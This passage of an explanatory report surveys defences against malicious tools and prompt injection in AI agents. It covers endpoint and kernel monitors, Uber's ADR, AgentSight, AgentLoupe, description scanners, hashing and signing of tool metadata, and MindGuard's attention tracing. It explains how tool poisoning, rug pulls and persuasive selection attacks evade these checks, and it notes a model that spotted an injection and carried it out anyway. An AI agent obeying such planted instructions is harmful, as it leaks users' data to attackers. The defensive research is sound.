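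The real setting is less favourable than the table assumes, because the finance team built its agent in Copilot Studio, which runs in Microsoft's cloud. An EDR sensor on the analyst's laptop would not record the agent's calls. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which presents a program for finding unapproved agents on company computers, excludes cloud agents for this reason. It also excludes agents inside virtual machines and containers, because a sensor on the host machine can't monitor their processes and connections.

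### The action and the reason for it

All five sensors record what the agent did, but not why the model did it, which determines whether it was an attack. The same query and call might have been legitimate if the analyst had asked for a fraud check on the last thirty invoices. *Evasive Intelligence* (2026) points out that malware analysts have long had this problem, since an upload to a cloud folder can be theft or a backup.

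CrowdStrike's January 2026 account of these attacks centres on this gap. It argues that code and data types set the security boundaries in ordinary software, while natural language sets them for an agent. The attack therefore takes place in what CrowdStrike calls the "reasoning layer", where the model interprets descriptions and decides what to do. Checking the tool's code reveals nothing wrong, and data loss prevention (DLP) software may miss the theft because it looks like a normal tool call. CrowdStrike recommends recording the agent's reasoning, learning its normal behaviour, and flagging risky sequences, such as a query about privileges followed by a request for administrator-level data.

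This account fits the invoice case well, but CrowdStrike gives no measurements to support it, and the article ends with an invitation to try the company's Falcon platform. CrowdStrike also sells AIDR, which can pass an agent's tool calls through a program on the user's machine and log the requests and responses. Microsoft sells monitoring products too, so both companies gain if customers conclude that their existing tools are inadequate.

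Better evidence comes from a monitor Uber built that records an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes more than ten months of use, during which the system grew to cover over 7,200 machines and 10,000 agent sessions a day. Once an hour, a small program reads the session files saved by Cursor, Cline and Claude Code and reconstructs the user's prompts, the agent's reasoning, and the tool calls with their arguments and results. One language model screens the sessions, and a second investigates the suspicious ones and can consult company policies, descriptions of known attacks and the source code of tools.

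ADR caught 28 of the 42 attacks in a benchmark of 302 tasks and raised no false alarms. Three other detectors each caught 8 to 17 attacks and raised 30 to 40 false alarms. The same team built ADR and the benchmark, so the benchmark may favour ADR. ADR's detection rate fell from 67 to 57 per cent without access to the tools' source code, which the provider of a remote server can withhold.

The system was less precise in daily use. Of the alerts that reached Uber's analysts, 34 per cent were real, 17 per cent came from harmless activity such as the company's own security tests, and 49 per cent were false. Li and colleagues say many of the false alarms were long, complicated sessions that the system passed on as a precaution. Most of the real incidents involved exposed credentials rather than manipulated tool choices, so the deployment provides little evidence of how well ADR detects a rogue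 tool.

A record of an agent's reasoning can contain direct evidence of an attack, as when Claude Sonnet 5 identified a prompt injection and carried it out anyway. After a selection attack, though, the recorded reason may be only that the tool seemed to match the request best, and an agent could record the same reason for choosing an honest tool.

### Attacks that ordinary monitors can catch

CrowdStrike's account applies to attacks made up of ordinary actions, but many attacks include something unusual. A rogue weather server might connect to an address that nobody in the company has used before, start a command shell or read a private key. A sensor can flag any of these without access to the model's reasons, because a weather server has no legitimate need to do them.

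Secrets with a fixed format are also easy to recognise. After ADR found hundreds of exposed credentials, Uber added a filter that checks prompts before they reach Cursor or Claude Code. It uses text patterns and a measure of randomness, not a language model. Of the 212 credentials it flagged, 206 were real (97.2 per cent precision), but Li and colleagues do not report how many it missed. A similar filter on tool arguments could catch the private key in Invariant Labs' addition example, if the key appeared there in plain text. It would not catch the invoice summary, which has no fixed format. Li and colleagues find that simple checks work for fixed patterns but fail when an attack depends on what a tool means or on company policy.

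On a developer's machine, even opening a shell or a key file may look normal, because coding agents run commands and read configuration files all day. *Detecting Shadow AI* argues that behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish an agent from ordinary software on such a machine.

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much operating-system records can show. The researchers recorded 4,047 sessions of Claude Code running on Claude Haiku 4.5, each in its own container. Some sessions were harmless, and others contained attacks, including altered versions of real MCP servers. For each session, they saved the tool list, the agent's conversation and the system calls, which are the requests programs make to the operating system to open files, start processes or connect to other machines.

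The first test used the default rules of Falco, an open-source monitor for Linux. At least one rule fired in every session, so Falco flagged every attack but also every harmless session. The rule for unexpected shells fired in 99.3 per cent of harmless sessions and 99.2 per cent of malicious ones. The default rules are meant for servers, where a new shell is suspicious, but Claude Code starts shells as part of its normal work.

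A rule against connections to unusual ports did better, firing in 13.4 per cent of malicious sessions and 4.6 per cent of harmless ones. But if 1 session in 1,000 is an attack, about 997 of every 1,000 alarms would still be false. King and colleagues did not test a commercial EDR product, which might have better rules.

### What trained detectors add

The same system calls were far more useful to detectors trained on examples of attacks. King and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random malicious session as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Falco scored 0.57 on both of their tests. The best trained detector, a small Llama model that read only a summary of the system calls, scored 0.92 on families of attack absent from its training.

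Different records were most useful for detecting different attacks. The table shows average scores for ten detectors, this time on kinds of attack they had seen in training.

| Attack | Tool list and conversation | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server secretly reads data and writes it to a log | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Instructions hidden in tool metadata | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Instructions hidden in retrieved documents | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
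| Preference manipulation | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

When a server's own code secretly copies data, the copying barely appears in the conversation, because the agent never learns of it, but it appears in the system calls. Of the twelve kinds of attack in the study, only preference manipulation, the category closest to selection attacks, scored below 0.75 with each type of record alone. That result is based on only 29 malicious sessions.

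These scores may be too high. A session counted as malicious only if the researchers' sensors had recorded the attack's effect, so attacks that left no trace did not count as misses. The best detector also relied partly on specific addresses and file names. When King and colleagues masked these and retrained it, its score on unfamiliar attacks fell from 0.92 to 0.76. The masking also removed clues that a real investigator would use, such as where the data went, so 0.76 may be too low.

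Even a good detector would give a large company many false alarms to check. On the altered MCP servers, the Llama detector caught 98.1 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flagged 2.6 per cent of the other sessions, when tested on kinds of attack it had seen in training. If it checked 10,000 sessions a day, about Uber's volume, and 10 were attacks, it would probably catch all 10 and raise about 260 false alarms, so roughly one alert in 27 would be real.

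The detectors also examine each session after it ends. They can help a company replace a stolen key before someone uses it, but they can't retrieve stolen data.

### Local and remote servers

King and colleagues could record the servers' system calls because they ran the servers in the same container as the agent. A user who connects to a remote server cannot record its system calls.

According to the security company Red Canary, a local server usually exchanges messages with the host through standard input and output, a direct channel between two programs on one machine, while a remote server uses web traffic. A network monitor therefore records none of the messages between the host and a local server. For a remote server, it may record that a session took place but not the tool's name or arguments, according to NHIMG, a site about the security of machine accounts.

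An endpoint sensor can watch a local server much as it watches any other program. Nebulock, which sells threat-hunting software, advises investigators to collect each new process, its full command line, the process that started it, and the network connections it makes. The table compares what a company can learn about the same action on the two kinds of server.

| What the rogue server does | Local server | Remote server |
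|---|---|---|
| Reads the user's private key | Endpoint sensor can record the file access | The server can't reach the file itself, but the agent may read it and send it |
| Starts a command shell | Endpoint sensor can record the new process | The shell runs on the provider's machine, out of sight |
| Forwards arguments to a new address | Endpoint and network sensors can record the connection | Only the provider can see the transfer |
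| Adds a recipient to an outgoing email | Sensors record a normal connection to the email service | The provider and the email service can see the recipient |
| Keeps a copy of the arguments | Endpoint sensor can record a write to disk | Only the provider can see the copy |

A program such as CrowdStrike's AIDR, placed between the host and a remote server, can log the arguments and the reply. This is more than a network monitor records, and in the invoice case the log would include the summary. The log doesn't show what the provider later does with the data.

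### How easy is it to catch a malicious tool?

Researchers disagree about this, which affects the attacks they study. In *MindGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present a defence that estimates which text influenced a tool call. They consider only attacks in which the agent misuses a trusted tool. They exclude attacks that run the malicious tool itself, arguing that users seldom authorise a malicious server to do anything risky and that conventional permission systems readily detect one that tries.

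Dai and colleagues start from nearly the opposite position, arguing that an agent generally can't verify what a tool did beyond the message it returned.

The two claims are partly compatible, because one is about a permission system and the other is about the agent. An agent that receives a correct forecast may not detect that the weather server also read a private key, but software that controls access to files could have blocked the read. King and colleagues' score of 0.98 for secret copying supports the view that such behaviour is detectable on a local machine. But their detectors were trained on similar attacks, and the conventional rules they tested were useless.

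MindGuard's assumption fails when the theft needs no extra permission. The postmark-mcp server was built to send email, so a permission system that allowed this would also have allowed the hidden copies. *AgentBound* (2025), which presents a system for restricting what MCP servers can access, reports a similar limit. It describes an attack that redirects cryptocurrency transfers to a private proxy. The new destination looks like any other value, and the attack makes no malicious use of the machine's resources.

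The assumption is weakest for remote servers, because a provider needs no permission on the user's machine to keep the arguments the host sends it. Dai and colleagues are therefore closer to the truth about the rogue tools hardest to detect, which do their job and keep what they receive. Their argument doesn't show that every malicious tool is invisible, since local servers leave traces that other software can detect even though the agent can't.

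Leaving out the execution of malicious tools also excludes a common kind of attack, which accounted for about half of the successes in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests.

### AgentSight

An agent's log may show why it ran a command but not everything the command then did. System records capture the command's effects but not the agent's reason for running it. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two sources without changing the agent's code.

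AgentSight uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, verified programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. One program attaches to the functions that encrypt and decrypt the agent's web traffic, so it can read the prompts and the model's responses as plain text. Another records new processes, opened files and network connections.

AgentSight then matches the model's responses with the events that follow, using three clues:

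- **Family.** It tracks which process started which, so it can trace a command back to the agent through several intermediate programs.
- **Time.** It looks for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a response.
- **Content.** It looks for file names, web addresses or commands from the response in the system calls.

A second language model reads the combined record and judges whether the actions fit the task.

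Zheng and colleagues tested this on a coding agent told to download and build a program. Following the program's documentation, the agent opened a web page where a hidden prompt led it to read the machine's list of user accounts and send the list to another server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model gave the session a high attack score because sending out the list had nothing to do with building the program. The other two case studies involved an agent stuck in a loop and the coordination of six coding agents. All three show that the method can work, but Zheng and colleagues do not report how often it misses attacks or raises false alarms.

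### AgentLoupe

AgentSight can lose track of an attack that continues after the agent has stopped. For example, an agent might write a script and schedule it to run every hour. The system's scheduler starts the script later, so its process does not descend from the agent's and runs far outside the time window.

*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by attaching labels to files, processes and connections. When AgentLoupe detects a new prompt to the model, it assigns a new numbered label to the part of the program that sent the prompt. A process that the agent starts inherits the label. If that process writes a file, the file gets the label too, and so does any program that later opens or runs the file. The label stays in place however long the delay. To stop labels from spreading to everything on the machine, AgentLoupe gives each independent prompt a new label and records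 that label's connection to the old one separately.

In one of two case studies, the agent installed a scheduled script that later connected to an attacker. AgentLoupe traced the connection through the script to the model session that produced the script. In the other case study, one session wrote a harmful instruction into a file that agents read at startup. A later session read the file and ran the command in response to an ordinary request, and AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file.

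Bao and colleagues conclude from AgentSight's design that it would have failed in both cases, but they leave a direct comparison on such attacks to future work. They also say they have not measured how often labels spread too far or fail to spread.

Both teams measured how much their tools slow down Claude Code on three similar tasks. Bao and colleagues also measured AgentSight on their own machine.

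| Task | AgentSight, original test | AgentSight, later test | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a program | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

The figures are averages of three runs in the original test and five in the later one, so small differences mean little. With labelling switched off, AgentLoupe appeared to make compiling 0.1 per cent faster, which must be chance. Following the labels accounts for most of the time it adds to compiling, which makes many system calls. Either delay would probably be acceptable on a developer's machine. Whether to store decrypted prompts may be harder to decide, since they can contain the confidential data the company is trying to protect.

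### From a linked call to a manipulated choice

Neither tool was tested on a poisoned tool description or a selection attack. If a company had run AgentLoupe on the machine with the invoice agent, the record would link the connection to the bank-details server with a particular exchange with the model. It would also contain the text of that exchange, including the analyst's question, the tool descriptions and the model's response with the invoice summary. Like any saved context, this record doesn't show which text caused the call, because the question and all the descriptions carry the same label. Someone reading the invoice tool's description would probably spot the instruction to collect thirty invoices. With dozens of tools and a less obvious instruction, finding the cause could take much longer.

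The second language model may help when the action clearly doesn't fit the task, as in AgentSight's test. Thirty invoices are a poor fit for a question about one supplier, so the model might flag the invoice case too. But the poisoned description gives fraud detection as the reason, and a monitoring model that reads this may accept it. Li and colleagues list attempts to influence the monitoring models among the risks to ADR.

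A selection attack is harder to detect because the call fits the task. If a user asks for the weather and the agent calls a rogue weather tool, the record links a weather request to a weather call. To show that the tool's description changed the choice, an investigator would have to know what the model would have chosen if the description had been neutral, and the record contains only what it did choose. The investigator could rerun the request with a neutral description, but a model's choice may vary between runs, so a single rerun would prove little. Even a clear difference would not show bad intent, because honest providers also write descriptions to get their tools chosen.

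## Checking tool descriptions at approval and after changes

A monitor examines a tool call after the description has influenced the model. A host or registry can check the description earlier, when the user approves the tool, and again whenever the text changes. These checks can catch overt commands and altered text, but they seldom catch ordinary persuasive wording, and they can't show what a remote server's code does.

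### Keyword rules

The simplest scanners search a description for suspicious patterns. Shaikh and Montaruli built one to see how many of their 45 attack scenarios it would stop. It flags commands that mention a tool or a web address, text in two common encodings, and descriptions longer than 500 characters. They also ran it on 125 legitimate descriptions from ten public servers, including GitHub's.

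| Rule | Attack scenarios flagged (of 45) | Honest descriptions flagged (of 125) |
|---|---|---|
| Command with a tool name or web address | 20 | 6 |
| Encoded text | 0 | 1 |
| More than 500 characters | 2 | 3 |
| Any of the three | 20 | 9 |

The rule about commands accounts for every scenario the scanner caught. Some of the 25 it missed had their instructions outside the description, for instance in the tool's results. Others had instructions that were presented as a policy or written in another language. Attacks that used Chinese or German text were among the most effective in the study, succeeding in 66 per cent of trials.

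Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that named another tool on the same server, as when a provider recommends a newer tool over an older one. This advice is useful, but its wording is much like that of tool shadowing, so a keyword rule flags it. At the measured rate of 7.2 per cent, a user with 50 legitimate tools would get three or four false warnings.

An attacker can also split an attack across a tool's description, code and results. *From Component Manipulation to System Compromise* (2025) presents 114 malicious test servers built to study how attacks use different parts of a server. It argues that existing defences are less effective against attacks that combine several parts.

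### Classifiers and language models as judges

A language model can recognise a command that a keyword rule would miss. Beretta and colleagues asked a model whether any tool description on a server showed signs of malicious activity. It passed a harmless addition tool but flagged their code-formatting tool, which requested the whole conversation, and a quotation tool with a hidden instruction to skim a fee from payments. They present this as a demonstration rather than a finished product. They also describe a file-reading tool that imitates a trusted one and claims to be secure, although its code skips the permission check. They report no verdict on it, and a model that read only the description would find little to object to.

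Dai and colleagues tested five detectors on five attacks, including their own, TSA, which refines a tool's description until a model picks the tool. Three detectors are hybrids that combine keyword rules with other methods. MCP-Guard, for example, applies keyword rules, then a trained classifier, and uses a language model if the classifier is not confident enough. The other two use only a language model. The table shows the share of descriptions each detector flagged on TSABench, the benchmark built from real MCP servers.

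| Detector | "Important" tag | ToolHijacker | GAPMA | AMA | TSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Scanner (hybrid) | 100% | 2.12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MCP-Shield (hybrid) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2.12% | 0% |
| MCP-Guard (hybrid) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GAPMA-D (language model) | 4.25% | 8.51% | 0% | 0% | 4.25% |
| LLM Detector (language model) | 90.1% | 85.3% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages suggest that each attack supplied 47 descriptions, so 4.25 per cent would be two descriptions. On MetaTool, the other benchmark, MCP-Guard flagged 6.36 per cent of TSA's descriptions, the highest rate of any detector against TSA.

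The hybrids' perfect score against the tag shows only that they recognise the tag. The text inside it was an unchanged copy of an honest description, so there was little for GAPMA-D, which checks for suspicious intent, to detect. The ToolHijacker results are more informative because its descriptions contain explicit commands to choose the tool. The hybrids missed nearly all of these descriptions, while LLM Detector caught most of them.

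These results don't include false alarm rates, and too many false alarms can make a detector useless. Dai and colleagues also tried PromptLocate, a program that finds planted instructions in text. It flagged every honest description because even those resemble instructions, so the researchers left it out of the comparison.

### Why persuasive wording passes

TSA's descriptions explain what the tool does and add that it is reliable or precise. An honest provider could write the same thing, so a scanner has no forbidden instruction to find. How much the wording can reveal depends on how often each kind of provider uses it:

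odds that the tool is rogue, given the text = prior odds × P(text | rogue) / P(text | honest)

Suppose that 1 tool in 1,000 is rogue, and that 60 per cent of rogue providers and 30 per cent of honest ones praise their tools' reliability. Such praise then doubles the odds that a tool is rogue, to about 2 in 1,000. If a scanner flagged every tool with such praise, about 998 in 1,000 flags would be wrong. A better language model might find other clues in the text, but the praise would still be just as common among honest providers.

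A false claim, by contrast, can in principle be checked. If a description falsely says that a rival tool is deprecated, a reviewer can look up the rival's project page. A scanner that reads only the description can't do this.

### Perplexity filters and specially trained models

Perplexity filters rely on the idea that inserted text makes a description read oddly. For a text of N tokens, w₁ to w_N,

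perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ ln p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability that a language model assigns to each token after reading the earlier ones. If the model gave every token a probability of 1/30, the perplexity would be 30. The filter flags texts above a threshold, which its users might set so that only about 1 per cent of honest texts exceed it. A windowed version scores short stretches separately, so that a few odd words stand out.

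ToolHijacker's developers tested both filters on 28 of its descriptions. The ordinary filter caught one and the windowed filter caught six. In the library of 9,650 tools, the windowed filter caught 2 of 14 malicious descriptions and wrongly flagged 2.99 per cent of the legitimate ones, or about 290 tools.

TSA goes further by trying to give its tool description a lower perplexity than the honest description it imitates. When this works, any threshold low enough to flag the imitation also flags the original.

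The same developers also tried telling the model to repeat a fixed phrase and ignore the description that follows. If the model doesn't repeat the phrase, the description is flagged as containing a planted instruction. This method missed all 28 descriptions, probably because a command to choose a certain tool has no effect when the model has no tools to choose from.

Two further defences train the model to resist planted instructions. StruQ separates trusted instructions from data and trains the model to follow only the trusted part. SecAlign trains it on examples of safe and unsafe responses to such attacks to prefer the safe ones. ToolHijacker still got the model to choose the attacker's tool for 93 to 99.7 per cent of requests against StruQ and 87 to 97 per cent against SecAlign.

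ToolHijacker's developers attribute these results to the lack of obvious instructions in its tool descriptions. But Dai and colleagues found that LLM Detector flagged 85.3 per cent of those descriptions, which makes this explanation doubtful. More likely, the model can't treat the descriptions as irrelevant data because it has to use them to choose a tool. These are early findings on older models, and newer training methods may do better.

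### What human reviewers notice

Dai and colleagues recruited 20 participants through the online platform Prolific to test whether people can spot manipulated descriptions. They prepared 20 sets of six descriptions. Each set contained one honest description and one from each of the five attacks. Five participants ranked the descriptions in each set from 1 (most suspicious) to 6 (least suspicious).

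Only the tagged descriptions (average rank 2.57) and ToolHijacker's (2.68) ranked as significantly more suspicious than the honest ones (4.03). TSA's descriptions averaged 4.00, GAPMA's 3.90 and AMA's 3.81.

Dai and colleagues conclude that people could not distinguish TSA's descriptions from honest ones. With 20 participants, the study could have missed a modest difference, but the gap of 0.03 doesn't suggest one. The participants also had an easier task than most users, because they knew to look for suspicious text and could compare six versions side by side. A security specialist might notice more, but it isn't clear what, since an honest provider could have written the same text.

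Review is more useful against open commands, if the reviewer sees the full text. Cline's approval prompt shows the description of the tool the agent wants to call, so a user could notice a command and refuse. The prompt doesn't help against tool shadowing, where it may show only the trusted tool's description, so someone has to read the rogue tool's description when the user installs the server.

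Reviewers can also miss hidden text, because some invisible characters reach the model but not the reader, as Beretta and colleagues warn. Attacks hidden this way failed in all 209 of Shaikh and Montaruli's trials, although other models might respond differently. A program can easily search for such characters.

### A rug pull, step by step

Suppose an attacker publishes a remote weather server with an accurate description and code that only returns forecasts. A scanner finds nothing wrong, the user approves the tool, and the host records the approval under the tool's name. For several weeks, the tool only returns correct forecasts.

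The attacker then adds an instruction to the description that makes the agent send private messages along with the location. The next time the host connects and requests the tool list, it receives the new text. If the host checks only whether the user has approved a tool of this name, it passes the new description to the model without asking the user again. When the user next asks about the weather, the agent sends the messages to the attacker. Afterwards, the attacker can restore the old description.

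With a local server, the change usually arrives as a new version of the package. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026), which covers a paper by Noma Security, reports that a server set to use the latest version downloads any new release each time the agent loads the server. A user can prevent this by specifying an exact version, but will then miss security updates until someone changes the version number.

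A developer can also carry out a rug pull by changing only the code and not the description, as the developer of postmark-mcp did in version 1.0.16. Users who had pinned an earlier version would have kept the harmless code.

### Comparing a stored hash

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. Changing even one character of the text gives a different string, and with a secure function nobody can feasibly find a second text that produces the same one. A host can therefore detect changes without keeping the whole description. When the user approves a tool, the host calculates

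h₀ = H(name, description, schema)

and stores the result. At each later connection it calculates h₁ from the metadata it has just received. If h₁ differs from h₀, it withholds the tool from the model until someone has reviewed the change.

Shaikh and Montaruli recommend hashing each tool's description and schema in this way. They found that all twelve of their agent setups request the tool list at most once per session, so comparing the hashes would take very little time. A host that refreshes the list during a session would have to repeat the comparison after each refresh.

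The hash has to cover the exact text the model receives. In Microsoft's invoice case, the summary shown to users stayed the same while the description for the model changed, so a hash of the summary alone would have missed the attack. The table shows what a hash of the full metadata can detect.

| What happens | Does a stored hash differ? | Another check that could help |
|---|---|---|
| The provider adds an instruction to the description | Yes | A scanner or reviewer reads the new text |
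| The provider adds another tool to an approved server | No, because the host has no hash for the new tool | The host requires approval for every new tool |
| The code of a local server changes | No | The host fixes the version or hashes the package |
| The code of a remote server changes | No | None on the user's side can verify the code |
| The tool was harmful from the start | No | A scanner or reviewer examines it before approval |
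| An honest provider corrects a spelling mistake | Yes | A reviewer approves the change |

The last row describes the main practical difficulty. If a user has 50 tools and each description changes twice a year, the host will ask for about 100 new approvals a year, nearly all of them for harmless changes. The user may soon approve them without reading them. A host could show only the words that changed so that an added instruction stands out, but an added sentence of praise would still look like ordinary marketing.

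### Signed metadata

A provider can sign a tool's metadata with a private key, and a host can verify the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that whoever holds the private key approved exactly this text, so the host can detect changes made by a registry or another intermediary. Signing also makes impersonation harder if the host knows which key belongs to the real provider. The developer of postmark-mcp could not have produced Postmark's signature, but that would have helped only users whose hosts expected a signature from Postmark.

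A signature doesn't show that the description is true. The developer of postmark-mcp could have validly signed version 1.0.16 with the same key as the harmless versions before it. A provider that carries out a rug pull can also sign the new description, so the host still needs a stored hash to notice that the text has changed.

How well signatures protect a host also depends on how it obtains the keys. *package security problems for ai agents* (2026) warns that a compromised registry can serve package descriptions that look signed but contain altered components. A host that accepts both the package and the key from this registry would gain little protection from the signature.

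SecureWorld's *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* describes how slowly such controls reached npm. The registry adopted its current form of signing in 2022, and records linking a package to its source became generally available in 2023. The article argues that the agent ecosystem has none of these controls, but npm's controls also cover local servers distributed through npm. The claim is more accurate for remote servers, which send their descriptions directly to the host rather than through a package registry.

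### How often servers turn harmful later

The value of a stored hash depends on how many rogue servers start out harmless. The security vendor OX Security analysed 542,207 software components between July and October 2026 for its report *Plug and Pray*. They came from npm, the Python registry PyPI, MCP servers and agent skills, which are sets of instructions an agent can load.

According to Infosecurity Magazine, OX found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22 per cent of the MCP servers it flagged. The magazine doesn't give the number of flagged servers, so the share of all MCP servers affected can't be calculated from this figure. OX also found code that runs during installation or import in 16 per cent of the flagged servers, and the two groups may overlap. Servers whose descriptions influence agents only through praise may not have been flagged.

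The magazine also reports that 67 per cent ran on infrastructure their publishers controlled, where nobody else can verify the code, and that 82 per cent were malicious in the first version OX observed. It doesn't state what either figure is a percentage of. The 82 per cent makes sense only as a share of components that OX judged malicious, which the context suggests were MCP servers.

On that reading, 82 of every 100 malicious servers were already harmful when OX first saw them. A hash stored at that point would have recorded the harmful version as the approved one. At most 18 became harmful later, and a hash of the metadata would have detected only those whose metadata changed. But the first version OX saw wasn't necessarily the first one published. A server that turned harmful before July would count as malicious from the start, and one that turned harmful after October would not count.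 Rug pulls may therefore be more common than these figures suggest.

OX also found an identifiable source owner for only 70 per cent of MCP servers, compared with 93 per cent of npm packages. This limits the value of signatures, since a valid signature from an unknown provider gives a user little reason to trust the tool. OX is a vendor that benefits from concern about these risks, so its figures need independent confirmation.

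### Who runs the checks

Most of these checks need few resources, but few of the systems that could run them do. Shaikh and Montaruli examined the code of eleven frameworks, which are software libraries for building agents, and compared them with a twelfth setup that used OpenAI's interface directly. None of the frameworks scanned tool descriptions, limited their length or compared them with earlier versions.

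The attack results were correspondingly similar. Across 9,720 combinations of setup, model and scenario, nine of the twelve setups had success rates between 23.4 and 26.1 per cent. A complete second run produced the same verdict in 93.5 per cent of the combinations, so the similarity is unlikely to be due to chance in a single run.

Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6 per cent, because it will not load two tools with the same name. This blocked the 14 scenarios in which the rogue server reused a trusted tool's name. The rule wasn't designed to stop tool poisoning, but other frameworks could easily adopt it. It would not stop name collision attacks that change the name slightly, such as by adding a version number. AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6 per cent, because it rarely completed the calls that would have sent the data out. Shaikh and Montaruli warn against treating AG2 as secure, since the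 model still requested those calls.

They sent five reports of such problems to four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of MCP's software development kit replied that the host is meant to guard against rug pulls by reviewing tool calls. LangChain replied that its library is supposed to pass on tool information unchanged. Microsoft pointed out that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted. deepset, the company behind Haystack, expects users to vet servers as they would any other outside service, but agreed to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation.

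These replies are partly reasonable, because a library may not know which description the user approved, while the host can store it. But reviewing calls is a poor substitute for checking descriptions, because a reviewer who sees only the call won't know that the description has changed.

Marketplaces could check servers before users install them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that MCP servers still lacked standardised review. OX Security reports that nine of eleven MCP marketplaces accepted its malicious test server without review, and that only GitHub's registry blocked it. In May 2026, the US National Security Agency listed insufficient approval controls among MCP's weaknesses, according to CYFIRMA's *EXPLOITATION OF MODEL CONTEXT PROTOCOL IN AGENTIC AI DEPLOYMENTS*. Even a marketplace that reviews every submission can check only the description it receives, and a remote server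 can send users a different one later. The host therefore still has to check the text that reaches its model.

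## Tracing which text caused a tool call

A scanner that flags a suspicious description can't show whether that text influenced a particular call. Several research teams have tried to trace each call back to the text that produced it. In CrowdStrike's metrics example, where the agent emails sales figures and copies in an attacker, a successful trace would attribute the email to the user's request and the extra recipient to the metrics tool's description. The host could then block the call and remove the metrics tool.

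Researchers have two main ways to find which text caused a tool call. They measure signals inside the model as it writes the call, or they change part of the text and have the model choose again.

### Following the model's attention

MindGuard, by Wang and colleagues, measures attention, which is the weight a language model gives to each earlier token in its context as it writes a new one. The weight controls how much that earlier token contributes to the calculation. MindGuard reads these weights after the model writes a tool call and before the host carries it out.

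The tracing method starts by locating the tokens that belong to the user's request, to each tool's description and parameters, and to the results of earlier calls. It also separates the new call's tool name from its argument values, because models often copy arguments word for word, which produces very strong attention that could hide the weaker signals behind the choice of tool.

MindGuard then combines the attention from all the model's layers, giving most weight to the middle ones, and removes "attention sinks". These are tokens that attract a lot of attention from the whole output but mean little. Without this filter, one model's average precision (a score for how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless calls) fell by 36 per cent.

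The remaining attention becomes a weighted graph, with arrows from the request and each tool to the two parts of the call. The weight of an arrow from source s to target t is

w(s, t) = Σ aᵢⱼ²

where aᵢⱼ is the attention from token i of the target to token j of the source. Squaring reduces the effect of noise. A hundred stray values of 0.01 add up to 1, but their squares add up to only 0.01, while a single value of 0.5 contributes 0.25.

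For every tool s that the agent did not call, MindGuard calculates

α(s, t) = w(s, t) / (w(u, t) + w(c, t))

where u is the user's request and c is the tool the agent did call. If α exceeds a chosen threshold for either the tool's name or the arguments, MindGuard flags the call and names s as the source. Suppose that, in the metrics example, the weights towards the arguments are 0.45 for the metrics tool, 0.30 for the request and 0.15 for the email tool. The metrics tool then scores 0.45 / 0.45 = 1. An unrelated calendar tool with a weight of 0.02 scores about 0.04. A threshold of 0.5 would flag the call and blame the right tool.

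Wang and colleagues call the property they want "decision-level security". A call has it if, for every malicious tool Tᵢ,

I(Tᵢ, (T_c, A_c)) ≤ θ

where I is the tool's influence on the call, T_c and A_c are the called tool and its arguments, and θ is a limit set in advance. Since nobody knows in advance which tools are malicious, the practical version uses a policy that lists forbidden sources. By default, MindGuard forbids influence from every tool except the one the agent calls.

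The researchers prove that any call that passes the check satisfies the practical definition. However, the proof measures influence by attention, so it shows only that attention to the other tools stayed within a limit, not that their text had no effect. That limit varies from call to call with the attention given to the request and the called tool.

### MindGuard's results

Wang and colleagues tested seven setups: Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, each with and without reasoning, and Phi-4, Mistral-7B and Gemma2-9B. The attacks were cases from the MCPTox benchmark that had succeeded against the model being tested. The harmless calls came from ToolACE, a dataset of ordinary tool requests with no poisoned descriptions.

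MindGuard's average precision was between 94 and 99 per cent. When it detected an attack, it identified the right tool in 95 to 100 per cent of cases. The check took less than a second on a data-centre graphics processor and used no extra tokens. Average precision ranged from 82 to 98 per cent in a harder test, where the harmless calls came from contexts containing a poisoned description that the model had ignored.

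Average precision summarises performance over all thresholds, and it depends on how common attacks are in the test. With Phi-4, 676 of the 1,096 calls in the easier test were attacks. But a company has to pick one threshold and use it where attacks are rare. The table shows the effect of the choice of threshold for Qwen3-8B with reasoning.

| Threshold | Attacks detected | False alarms, clean context | False alarms, ignored poison |
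|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 98.6% | 8.2% | 30.0% |
| 0.5 | 95.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% |
| 0.7 | 91.9% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.9 | 87.4% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Subtler attacks get lower scores. Wang and colleagues give two examples for the same model, with scores of 0.51 and 0.38. In one of them, the attack made a navigation tool shift the destination by 25 degrees of longitude. They present these scores as evidence that MindGuard still detects such attacks, but a threshold of 0.5 would miss the one that scored 0.38, and a threshold low enough to catch both would flag about 1 in 12 clean calls. They also report that descriptions this subtle seldom worked, but they did not test an attacker who searches automatically for descriptions that work.

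### Where attention falls short

MindGuard needs access to the model's attention, which commercial providers don't give their customers. Wang and colleagues therefore intend it mainly for companies that run their own commercial models, but also for organisations that run open ones. They tested it only on open models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) points out that a detector that reads the content of tool calls can run on a gateway outside the model. The two methods' results can't be compared directly because their data and threat models differ.

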